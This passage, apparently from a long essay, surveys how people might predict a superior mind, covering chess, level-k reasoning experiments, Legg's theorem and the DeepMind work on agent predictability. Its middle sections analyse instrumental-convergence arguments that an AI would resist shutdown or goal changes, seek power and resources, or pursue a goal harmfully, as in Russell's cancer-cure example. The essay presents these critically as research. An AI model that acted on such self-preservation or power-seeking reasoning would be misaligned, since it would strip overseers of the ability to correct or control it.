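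The club player can predict Deep Blue's move without a machine when the position is forced. If check leaves Deep Blue with one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it. If she captures its queen with a piece that it can safely take back, she can be nearly certain that it will. The copying argument explains why these predictions are easy. She could have found the moves herself, so copying them wouldn't improve her play. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between two agents. This could be true only on average, because even an enormous gap produces no surprise in a forced position.

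Vinge's Principle also does not apply to games simple enough to play perfectly. A superintelligence can do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the basic strategy. Its opening move may still be unpredictable, since all nine squares lead to a draw with correct play and it might choose any of them, but the choice gives it no advantage. Arbital adds that this holds only while the agent stays within the game. A program that found a way to send radio signals from its own circuits could connect to the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

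In chess, the club player can at least list the legal moves and know that Deep Blue will choose one of them. Outside games, she may not be able to list the options. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want to cool their house. They wouldn't recognise it as a solution, because they don't know the facts about nature that make it work. They would have had no chance of predicting that someone cleverer would build one.

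Predicting most of an agent's actions is much easier than predicting them all. Suppose the club player has a 90 per cent chance of predicting each of Deep Blue's moves, and her errors are independent. Her chance of predicting every move in a forty-move game is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. If she played the moves she predicted, she would make about four mistakes a game, and against a strong opponent one mistake can be enough to lose. Her errors would probably also fall in the difficult positions, where Deep Blue's strength matters most, so she could predict nine moves in ten and still be a much weaker player.

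Whether that is good enough depends on what she wants the predictions for. For a newspaper column about the match, 90 per cent accuracy could be plenty, but someone who has bet her house that Deep Blue won't sacrifice a rook needs to be right about that particular move.

### Legg's theorem

The copying argument treats intelligence as a matter of making good decisions. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a related result about complexity, which has an exact definition. The result concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program could generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… has very low complexity, because a program only has to repeat "01" forever. A sequence that begins with the results of a million coin tosses normally has high complexity, because the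 program has to contain those results.

A predictor is also a program. It reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. In Legg's terms, it learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it made before that. He gave predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

Even so, every predictor fails on some sequence. We can construct one by making each symbol the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous symbols. For example, one predictor guesses whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second symbol is 0, which produces a tie and another guess of 0. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, even though the sequence is 101010…, which a child could continue.

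The program for this contrary sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence up to some complexity *n*, its contrary sequence must have complexity greater than *n*, because the predictor can't learn it. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be about *n* or more. Legg also showed that some predictors only slightly more complex than *n* can learn every sequence up to that complexity.

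This sounds like a mathematical version of Vinge's Principle, but it depends on the requirement to learn every sequence. Simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, if a sequence starts with a million 0s and 1s chosen by coin toss and then contains only 0s, a predictor that always guesses 0 will make about half a million mistakes and no more after that.

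Predicting one particular agent doesn't require predicting every agent of the same complexity, and that agent may be one of the easier ones to predict. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, has a similar limitation. It rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program has some non-trivial behaviour, but programmers can still prove a great deal about particular programs.

Complexity in Legg's sense is also different from intelligence. Minimax, the procedure for playing perfect chess, would fit on a page of code, though it would take too long to run. A long list of random moves is far more complex, but following it produces terrible chess.

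Legg proved that some single sequences defeat every predictor much simpler than themselves, but also that computing these sequences takes an extraordinarily long time. One short predictor is enough for all sequences that a program can generate reasonably quickly, which here allows nearly 2ⁿ steps to produce the *n*th symbol. After seeing *n* symbols, this predictor runs every program up to *n* symbols long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and copies one that has matched the sequence so far. It could presumably predict an agent that has to act in real time, but after only a hundred symbols it might need around 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess.

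When predictors have limited time, the theorem again resembles Vinge's Principle. Legg notes that similar results hold for measures of complexity that count computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. A predictor able to learn everything that agents could produce within a given amount of computation would need about that much computation too. This result still concerns a whole class of agents, and it allows the predictor a long series of mistakes before it succeeds, so it doesn't help someone worried about what a superior mind will do first.

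### Guessing what other people will guess

The simple program that writes the opposite of every guess wins because it has access to the predictor's guesses. People want the same advantage in many games, so each player has to think about what the others are thinking. Economists have measured how many steps of this reasoning people take.

In the best-known test, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who doesn't think about the others might choose any number, so such players average 50. Someone who expects this chooses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to choose 33.3 chooses 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule that a player who takes *k* steps chooses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The number of steps is the player's depth of reasoning.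 Each step brings the number closer to zero, the only number everyone could choose without anyone wishing they had chosen differently.

The deepest reasoner doesn't necessarily win. If a large group averages 30, the target is 20, and someone who chose 22 beats someone who reasoned all the way to zero. According to a Berlin School of Economics summary of their work, Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler conclude that it is rational to stop reasoning early if you expect others to do so. To predict a brilliant player's number, one therefore has to know both how far he can reason and how far he thinks everyone else will.

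Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta's *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014) proposes a model that separates these two things. A player keeps reasoning until the next step no longer seems worth the effort, and the last step she took is her cognitive bound. The effort depends on her ability and the difficulty of the game, while the value of a step depends on what she could win. She doesn't consider whether later steps might justify the effort, because she can't evaluate thoughts she hasn't had.

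Her bound also limits the opponents she can imagine. If she can take *k* steps, she can work out the choices only of opponents who take at most *k* − 1, because she needs her last step to reply. In the simplest version of the model, if she believes her opponent will take *m* steps, she plays one step beyond him, at level *m* + 1, unless that exceeds her bound, in which case she plays at level *k*. With a bound of five, she plays at level three if she thinks he will take two steps, and at level five if she thinks he will take four. If she thinks he will take eight, or eight hundred, she still plays at level five, because her reasoning stops at her own bound, as the club player's simulation of the grandmaster did.

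The model also allows the bound on a player's reasoning steps to disappear. After three or four steps, she may notice that every step repeats the same operation, and the remaining steps then take her almost no effort. In the two-thirds game, she would see that the numbers approach zero. A superintelligence couldn't follow the chain any further than that. She still might not know what number it would choose, because that would depend on what it believed about her.

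### Testing the model

Alaoui and Penta tested their model with a simpler game, adapted from one by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who chooses exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens. If both choose the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the other player would naturally choose 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the chain ends because the best reply to 11 is also 11. Each number from 19 down to 12 therefore corresponds to a definite number of steps of reasoning.

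The players were 120 undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Half learned whether their opponents studied humanities or maths and sciences. The other half first took a test of logical and strategic puzzles, including a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, and learned whether they and their opponents had scored "high" or "low". Alaoui and Penta expected students to regard the maths and sciences students and the high scorers as better at this sort of reasoning. Below, "higher-labelled" refers to these two groups and "lower-labelled" to the other two.

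Everyone played against someone with their own label and against someone with the other label. They also played against a number that a student with the other label had chosen when playing against another student with that same label. This last condition tested whether they thought about what their opponents believed about *their* opponents. The students played every version again with the bonus for undercutting raised from 20 tokens to 80. They saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from earlier rounds. Their average choices were:

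| Opponent | Higher-labelled, bonus 20 | Higher-labelled, bonus 80 | Lower-labelled, bonus 20 | Lower-labelled, bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own label | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Other label | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Other label, playing among themselves | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus lowered the average in all six comparisons, as the model predicts, and the differences were statistically significant. Students acted as if they had reasoned further when more money was at stake.

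The evidence about opponents is less clear. With the small bonus, higher-labelled students chose somewhat higher numbers against lower-labelled opponents, which suggests that they expected those opponents to stop sooner. The difference between 17.3 and 17.7 was only weakly significant, while the difference between 17.3 and 18.0 was much more strongly significant. With the large bonus, the pattern disappeared. Alaoui and Penta suggest that higher-labelled students thought lower-labelled students would reason just as well if the prize was big enough.

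Lower-labelled students made almost the same choices whoever they faced. The model predicts this for people already at their bound, since a better opponent can't make them reason further. But students who ignored the labels would have produced the same averages.

The results in the table are also a reason not to treat a low number as a sign of intelligence. Lower-labelled students chose lower numbers than higher-labelled students in every condition. The most profitable choice was usually 17 or 18, and a student who had worked out the whole chain of reasoning and chosen 11 would have earned the least in nearly every condition.

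### Ability or belief?

A student may choose 17 because they can't reason any further or because they think the opponent will choose 18. Alaoui and Penta developed a way to tell these cases apart in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (2017), a working paper that Alaoui, Janezic and Penta published in a journal in 2020.

After the original games, 80 of the 120 students received a short tutorial explaining how the chain of best replies leads perfectly rational players to 11. They then played again, with the smaller bonus, against opponents who hadn't received the tutorial. The tutorial contained no information about how other students played, so a student who had chosen 17 because she expected her opponent to choose 18 should choose 17 again, while one who had chosen it because she couldn't reason any further might now choose something lower.

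The tutorial made the most difference to lower-labelled students facing higher-labelled opponents, whose choices fell by an average of 1.92. Against opponents with their own label, the average fell by 0.85 for lower-labelled students and by 0.71 for higher-labelled ones. Higher-labelled students facing lower-labelled opponents showed no significant change. These results make it much more likely that limited ability, not indifference to the labels, had kept the lower-labelled students' choices so steady.

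The tutorial does not seem to have simply made everyone think of 11. If it had, higher-labelled students should also have chosen clearly lower numbers against lower-labelled opponents, and they did not. When both players had received the tutorial, only about half of the students followed it to its conclusion and chose 11.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 new students who received no labels. This time, the tutorial made no significant difference to how they played against untutored opponents. Beliefs about their opponents seem to have determined these students' choices, and Alaoui and colleagues infer that people who know nothing about an opponent tend to assume they themselves are the more sophisticated player. If so, people may never reason as far as they can against a superior mind, because they don't realise they are facing one.

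These students did think about what motivated their opponents. The researchers first raised a student's own bonus to 80 while she played against a number that someone had chosen in a game with the smaller bonus. Choices fell slightly, though the evidence for this was borderline. When the opponent's bonus was also 80, choices fell by a further 0.55 on average, presumably because students expected an opponent with more to gain to think harder.

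Other work attributes people's choices more to beliefs and habits than to ability. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* describes an experiment in which at least 60 per cent of participants departed, for reasons other than limited ability, from how rational players would choose if they expected rationality from one another. Their choices seemed to follow natural rules of thumb. This is compatible with the tutorial results, since a person can have a limit to her reasoning without usually reaching it. But she may not usually reach it, so a typical person's choice in such a game is a poor guide to the most sophisticated opponent she could imagine.

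People can also learn about an opponent by playing it repeatedly. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 students play 100 rounds against each of two computer programs. One program predicted the student's next choice from past ones. The more sophisticated program also considered how its own moves would influence the student. Students in one role played differently against the two programs and won fewer points against the sophisticated one. Students in the other role didn't adjust. Their option with the highest possible payoff was the one a perfect player would use least, and many kept choosing it. The two groups were about equally good at strategic learning, so the structure of the game, rather than a difference in ability, seems to have kept the second group from adapting.

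People also try to predict AI systems that they believe reason better than they do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) asked 72 students to play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a £3 prize, split between winners in a tie. The students chose 29 on average against two other students, and 4.2 per cent chose zero. Against the language models ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, the average fell to 23, and 15.3 per cent chose zero. Practice may explain part of the fall, since everyone played against people first. But of the eleven students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by all choosing it.

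Both models, which were much weaker than current systems, chose 50. (*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests newer models on games in which the correct choice can require ten steps of reasoning.) The students who chose zero had greatly overestimated the models, but each still won the full £3 because any number below 50 beats two players who both choose 50. If the models had reasoned as well as these students expected, each student would have tied with them and received £1.

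## Predicting a superior mind's aims and results

The club player is more confident that Deep Blue will beat her than she is in her prediction of any one of its moves. Since the result of a game depends entirely on the moves, it isn't obvious where her confidence about the result comes from if she can't predict them.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* presents a thought experiment. Suppose that at every turn the club player has to say how likely Deep Blue is to play each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each a 5 per cent chance. That forecast is well calibrated, which means that moves she gives a 5 per cent chance are played about one time in twenty. Imagine a second machine, RandomBlue, which picks its move at random using her probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is the same for both machines.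 But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily, because a machine that moves at random will soon give away its queen.

A perfect reasoner couldn't hold both opinions. A machine's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of all the games in which it wins, and the club player's forecasts give each game the same probability whichever machine is playing. If she could do the sum, she would get the same chance of winning for both machines and see that her forecasts of Deep Blue's moves needed correcting. But with 20 options a turn, there are about 10⁵² ways for a machine to play 40 moves. She can't add those up, so she has to forecast the result from what she knows about Deep Blue's aim and record.

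A surprising move also means opposite things in the two cases. When every move has a 5 per cent chance, no move is more surprising than another, so suppose she knows a little more. In some position, she gives a 90 per cent chance to an obvious recapture and 1 per cent to a move that leaves a knight where she can take it. If RandomBlue leaves the knight, she takes it and expects to win sooner. She gave the move a low probability because she thought it was bad, and RandomBlue picked it by chance.

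If Deep Blue leaves the knight, she should expect to lose sooner. Deep Blue chose its move because it rated that move above every other, including the recapture. The recapture may have been worse than she thought, but the knight move also had to beat the remaining 18 moves, so the most likely explanation is that it is much better than it looks.

She can't tell from the move alone which machine she is facing, since she gave that move a 1 per cent chance with either one. She has to know already that her opponent is strong. People who wrongly believe an opponent is strong will treat its blunders as deep plans, at least until they see how the game turns out.

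### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who doubted that anyone could simulate another mind without a theory, described a general method, the intentional stance, for making forecasts like the club player's. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever those beliefs and desires make reasonable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate this with a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. Someone who describes the bear this way can guess how it might act as the climate changes, without studying its brain or deciding whether bears really have beliefs.

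If the club player tried to predict Deep Blue's moves like this, she would run into Vinge's Principle, because finding the most reasonable move in each position takes as much skill as playing it. She avoids the problem by predicting that Deep Blue will play whichever move serves it best, without identifying the move. She then asks how a game is likely to go against an opponent who does that at every turn.

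To use the stance this way, she has to know what the other player wants, roughly what he believes and can do, and that he is good enough at this kind of task to overcome whatever stands in his way. He may not want to win. A grandmaster playing his seven-year-old daughter may be trying to lose without her noticing, and he will probably succeed at that too. Most of this is easy to know about Deep Blue, because its programmers built it to win, it has the whole board in its memory, and the rules limit what it can do.

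When nobody can tell the predictor what an agent wants, she may be able to infer it from what the agent has achieved. Arbital suggests looking for a short description that fits the results of the agent's past actions. If a stranger's last hundred chess games all ended with his opponent in checkmate, he probably wants to win, and his next game will probably end the same way. This method needs a record of past results, which doesn't exist for a mind that nobody has met.

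### Means that suit many ends

Arbital also describes a case in which explorers find a huge alien machine with pipes of hard metal, which keep their shape, and superconducting cables, which carry electrical power efficiently. The explorers can tell that the machine's builders were intelligent and needed energy, even if they never learn what the energy was for.

The same inference can run forwards, from the existence of a capable agent to what it will probably try to get. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out two theses about this. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might want nothing but paperclips. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same means. Bostrom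 lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro had reached similar conclusions in 2008.

They argue that a switched-off agent can't make paperclips, calculate the digits of pi or fetch the coffee, so nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on. If someone changes a paperclip maker's goal to having as few paperclips as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so given its current goal, it should prevent the change. Energy, money and computing power also help with most goals. The club player reasons similarly when she predicts that the grandmaster won't give up his queen for nothing. She doesn't know his plan, but a queen would be useful in nearly all the plans he might have.

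This argument relies on the fact that many goals are easier to achieve in some situations than in others. It doesn't require imagining the agent's thoughts, so an author who couldn't write a superintelligence's private reasoning could still predict that it would rather have a power station than not.

Bostrom later argued from the two theses that a catastrophe for humanity might be the default result of creating a superintelligence. If such a mind probably won't want what humans want, but will want resources and safety from interference, it has a reason to take what humans have and to get rid of anyone who might stop it.

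### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to this argument because an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and he might well fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what it would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives, all of which depend on what else it wants.

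To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who is perfectly rational and whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how much she wants it, and no outcome is more likely than any other to score high. Gallow then asks whether Sia's rationality alone makes some of her choices more likely than others.

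In a single decision between two acts, Sia's desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other, even if the first is "seize the power station" and the second is "carry on calculating pi". Gallow lets Sia care about what she does as well as what it leads to, so she may dislike taking time away from her calculations.

With more options, or with several decisions in a row, Gallow does find some biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome might be wonderful or terrible by her standards, while the value of an act that could lead to any of fifty outcomes is an average over them, and so will probably be middling. Acts with extreme values are more often the best of several options. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the favoured act, against 33 and 29 per cent for the other two.

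She also tends to make choices that leave her more options later. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of nine others. She takes today's only if she prefers it to all nine. If each of the ten prizes is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits nine times in ten.

Finally, Sia leans towards keeping her desires, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. She changes her desires only if *a* with new ones is her favourite, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this item,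 on the ground that an agent that abandons a goal isn't thereby failing to pursue a goal it has. But Sia still has her old desires when she decides whether to change, and she judges the change by them.

None of these biases amounts to a drive for survival or resources. Gallow shows this with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Pulling the trigger opens up more choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull it. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it gives at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe.

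### Does power help with everything?

An online commenter replied that an agent with nearly any random set of desires would value control over the future, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow answered that he wasn't at all confident about what would happen in such a decision. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved something close to the commenter's claim.

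Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if an agent in it could bring about everything it could bring about in the other, and more besides. "Everything" includes chancy results, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain. If an agent with random desires has to choose between two such positions, it is more likely than not to choose the more powerful one. It can never do worse there, since it could always do what it would have done in the weaker position, and with some desires it can do better. (If the two are equally good, it picks at random.)

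A stronger result holds when the extra power helps an agent whatever its goal. Suppose the weaker position gives the agent at most a 70 per cent chance of what it wants, and the stronger one would raise that chance a little for any goal. The agent will then choose the stronger position with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks his results support some of the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get the outcomes that would have followed its destruction just by doing nothing, so survival rarely reduces its power and normally adds to it.

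This contradicts Gallow less than it seems to. Gallow's even odds apply to single acts, whereas Tarsney compares positions that open up further choices, where Gallow also found a bias. They still disagree about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, which they can reach by more than one route, while Gallow's may also care about the route. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power, but suggests that if we know nothing about its desires, we should think it just as likely to enjoy seeking it, so power would keep its advantage on balance. This is reasonable for a mind about which nobody knows anything, but the people who train an AI system know something about it and may have tried to make it dislike seeking power.

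Tarsney's first two proofs apply only when one position includes everything the other offers, but most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown desires would prefer. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving 8⅓ per cent for each of the rest.

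An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, where it can avoid the disaster for certain, to the second, where the disaster has an 8⅓ per cent chance. An agent that only wants to achieve one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of about 11 per cent. Nobody can say which position an agent would find more useful without knowing what it wants.

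Tarsney thinks convergence predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. For an agent that cares only about outcomes, nothing could be better than absolute power. If future AI systems instead live among many others of similar strength, as powerful people do now, seeking power will often be risky and will require them to give up other things they want, so the theorems will predict much less.

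Even absolute power needn't reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so accommodating that any of them would get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the subject tend to conflate. The first is that power may be useful for many goals, the second is that agents may therefore pursue it, and the third is that they may pursue it so far that success would permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Money is useful to Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states,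 which can seek power without wiping out all their competitors. Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the leading informal arguments and theorems haven't established it.

The main formal result he criticises is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They showed, roughly, that if one choice leads to more options than another, it will be at least as good under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so agents will tend to avoid it.

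Thorstad responds by inventing Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If designers replace the off state with Dreamland, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there, which gives designers an easy way to make an agent harmless. If a sensible agent would instead treat Dreamland as a single option, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. This objection works against arguments that count states, but it is weaker against Tarsney's first two results, which compare what an agent could bring about from each position.

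Instrumental convergence therefore supports a modest forecast about a mind whose goals are unknown. If it cares mainly about outcomes, it will tend to prefer more means to fewer when it gives up little to get them. Tarsney observes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. But the theorems don't establish that probability, which depends on the system's actual goals and on what it would have to give up to seek power.

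### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Suppose instead that an observer knows exactly what an agent wants and has a complete record of what it has done. She may still be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new, because she doesn't know what it believes about the new place. Bellot and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated how much she can learn from such a record.

They assume that the AI acts on an internal model of causes and effects and chooses whatever that model predicts will serve its goal best. They also assume that the model is "grounded", meaning it gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training environment. An AI is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. For example, if there are ten treatments for a disease, she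 might prove that the AI will never prescribe the third but have no idea which of the other nine it will choose. The proof would still be very useful if the third treatment were dangerous.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, so ruling out one would identify the other. There are five equally common kinds of patient. Two have a particular blood pressure, and B helps both while A helps only one. The AI has learned all this correctly. Its owners now want to use it on people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure.

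For the first two kinds of patient, the second drug changes nothing. Nobody has ever seen the other three kinds with that blood pressure, so at least two sets of beliefs about them fit the AI's training data perfectly. The AI may believe that B would help two of the three and A none. It then expects B to help four of the five kinds and A only one, so it prescribes B. Or it may believe that A would help all three and B none. It then expects A to help four of the five kinds and B two, so it prescribes A.

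The most extreme beliefs the AI could hold set the bounds on each treatment's advantage. Among the kinds of patient whose response is known, B helps one more than A does. That is one kind in five, an advantage of 0.2. If the AI believes that A would help all three of the other kinds and B would help none, B's advantage falls by 0.6, so it can be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. By the same reasoning, A's advantage can be as low as −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage is above zero. Both are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

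She could do so if training had covered more of the new situation. Suppose nine patients in ten had already had that blood pressure, and among them B had helped enough extra people to give it an advantage of 0.3. The unknown tenth could reduce this by at most 0.1, leaving B ahead by at least 0.2, so the AI would certainly prescribe it.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, which mostly makes prediction harder. The worst possible case is −1, a value the observer could have stated without any data.

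| What the observer can assume | Lowest advantage of B | Lowest advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model fits its training exactly, and the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a substitute goal, which it counts as met in at least 90 per cent of the cases where treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
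| Something unknown has changed patients' blood pressure, and 90 per cent now have the level in question | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something unknown has changed patients' blood pressure, and nothing else is known | −1 | −1 |

A superintelligent observer with the same records would face the same limits, so they don't come from the AI being cleverer than the observer. An observer could narrow them by watching the AI in more environments or by learning more about how the causes are related.

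Knowing the AI's goal isn't enough to predict the result either. In the example, the first set of beliefs happens to be true. An AI with the second set would have the same goal of helping its patients recover, but it would prescribe A and help one in five of them when it could have helped four in five. Deep Blue doesn't have this problem, because the rules of chess are the same in positions it has never encountered.

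### Where forecasts of results fail

Some agents have no consistent goal for a forecaster to discover. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If a host offers her tea or coffee, and then offers to exchange her choice for water, she ends up with water. If he first offers coffee or water, and then offers to exchange her choice for tea, she ends up with tea. The result depends on the order of the offers, and making her better at getting what she wants wouldn't help anyone predict it. A mind whose goals change as it learns is hard to predict for a similar reason, since a forecast based on its present goals may be wrong by the time it acts.

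Strong opposition also makes results uncertain. The club player can predict a game because one player is stronger than the other. Under the rating system that chess federations use, a player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points, but two equally rated players should score 50 per cent each, whether they are beginners or grandmasters. Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 match by 3½–2½. A spectator who knew only that both sides played superbly had little idea who would win. Someone forecasting a contest between two superintelligences would be in the same position, even if she knew what both of them wanted.

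In other cases, intelligence doesn't affect the result much. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if more computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because people can already play it perfectly. A problem with one excellent solution and no clues to where it lies isn't rich either. If a safe has a random six-digit combination and gives no sign of how close a guess is, a superintelligence that can't examine the mechanism has the same one-in-a-million chance on its first try as anyone else. It might do much better by persuading the owner to open the safe, but that is a different, richer problem.

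Luck can hide an advantage for a while. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game has about an 84 per cent chance of winning the majority of 101 games. Forecasts of what a superior mind will achieve are therefore more reliable over many attempts than over one, and people who worry about a single disastrous event can't rely on that averaging.

Finally, a correct forecast of the result may leave out how the system achieves it, which can be what people most need to know. In chess, how Deep Blue wins hardly matters to the loser. But Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living person, because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. Thorstad doubts that a system with a good understanding of morality would take the request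 so literally. Still, a prediction that the system would find a cure could be correct whether or not it gave people tumours.

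## Understanding superior reasoning after the fact

The people in Russell's example could have asked the system how it planned to cure cancer, and the answer would have helped them if they could follow it. Vinge thought that Mark Twain could follow an explanation of the modern world but a goldfish couldn't. A person who meets a superior mind will want to know whether she, like Twain, could follow its explanations.

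Until recently, philosophers had no superior minds to learn from, so they argued from what concepts, languages and explanations are like in general. Since 2016, people have been able to study the play of programs that are better than any human at Go and chess. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians began trying to understand the solutions.

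### Truths beyond a mind's reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known definition of cognitive closure in 1989, which Vlerick and Boudry (2017) quote and explain in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. A type of mind is closed to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons.

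Closure concerns only what the linguist Noam Chomsky calls mysteries, which people couldn't solve even in principle, as opposed to problems, which they could. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but this doesn't count as closure, because a cleverer species in our place couldn't observe it either. Questions that people never answer because they lack the time or the interest don't count either.

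McGinn's main example is consciousness. He accepts that the brain produces it and that this has a natural explanation, but he thinks humans will never find that explanation. He conjectures that people understand things by identifying simple parts and the laws by which they combine. That works well for a wave, which is a pattern in the motion of water molecules, but McGinn doesn't think brain cells add up to an experience such as seeing red in any comparable way. If he is right, a mind that formed its concepts differently might find the explanation obvious and still have no way to convey it to us.

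Nagel had already suggested in his essay on bats that some facts may be beyond human concepts, and he argued for this at more length in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. Nagel imagines a whole species like them, with a language we could translate into part of ours and a good deal of knowledge about the world. If we had never existed, electricity would still obey Maxwell's equations, so there would still be truths that the species couldn't conceive. Nagel then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to that species. They could truthfully say that some things are beyond us, and this would be true even if they didn't exist.

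This argument makes it hard to deny that humans could be closed to something, but it doesn't show that we are, because Nagel has to imagine the higher beings. His comparison is also less bleak than the goldfish comparison. A nine-year-old can learn that a lamp lights only when the switch completes a circuit, and that copper carries a current while rubber doesn't. Someone in that position would understand part of what a superior mind told her, though she might not realise how much she was missing.

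### Why there might be no such limit

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans can understand anything that can be explained. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he considers the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, much as pencil and paper have helped people to think for centuries. If our brains lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

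The first half of this argument relies on the well-established fact that, with enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can run any program that any other computer can run. A person with enough time and paper can do the same. If a superior mind is a kind of computer, a human could carry out every step of its reasoning. But she might not understand the steps, just as the novice who works through a chess program by hand can't explain why its moves are good.

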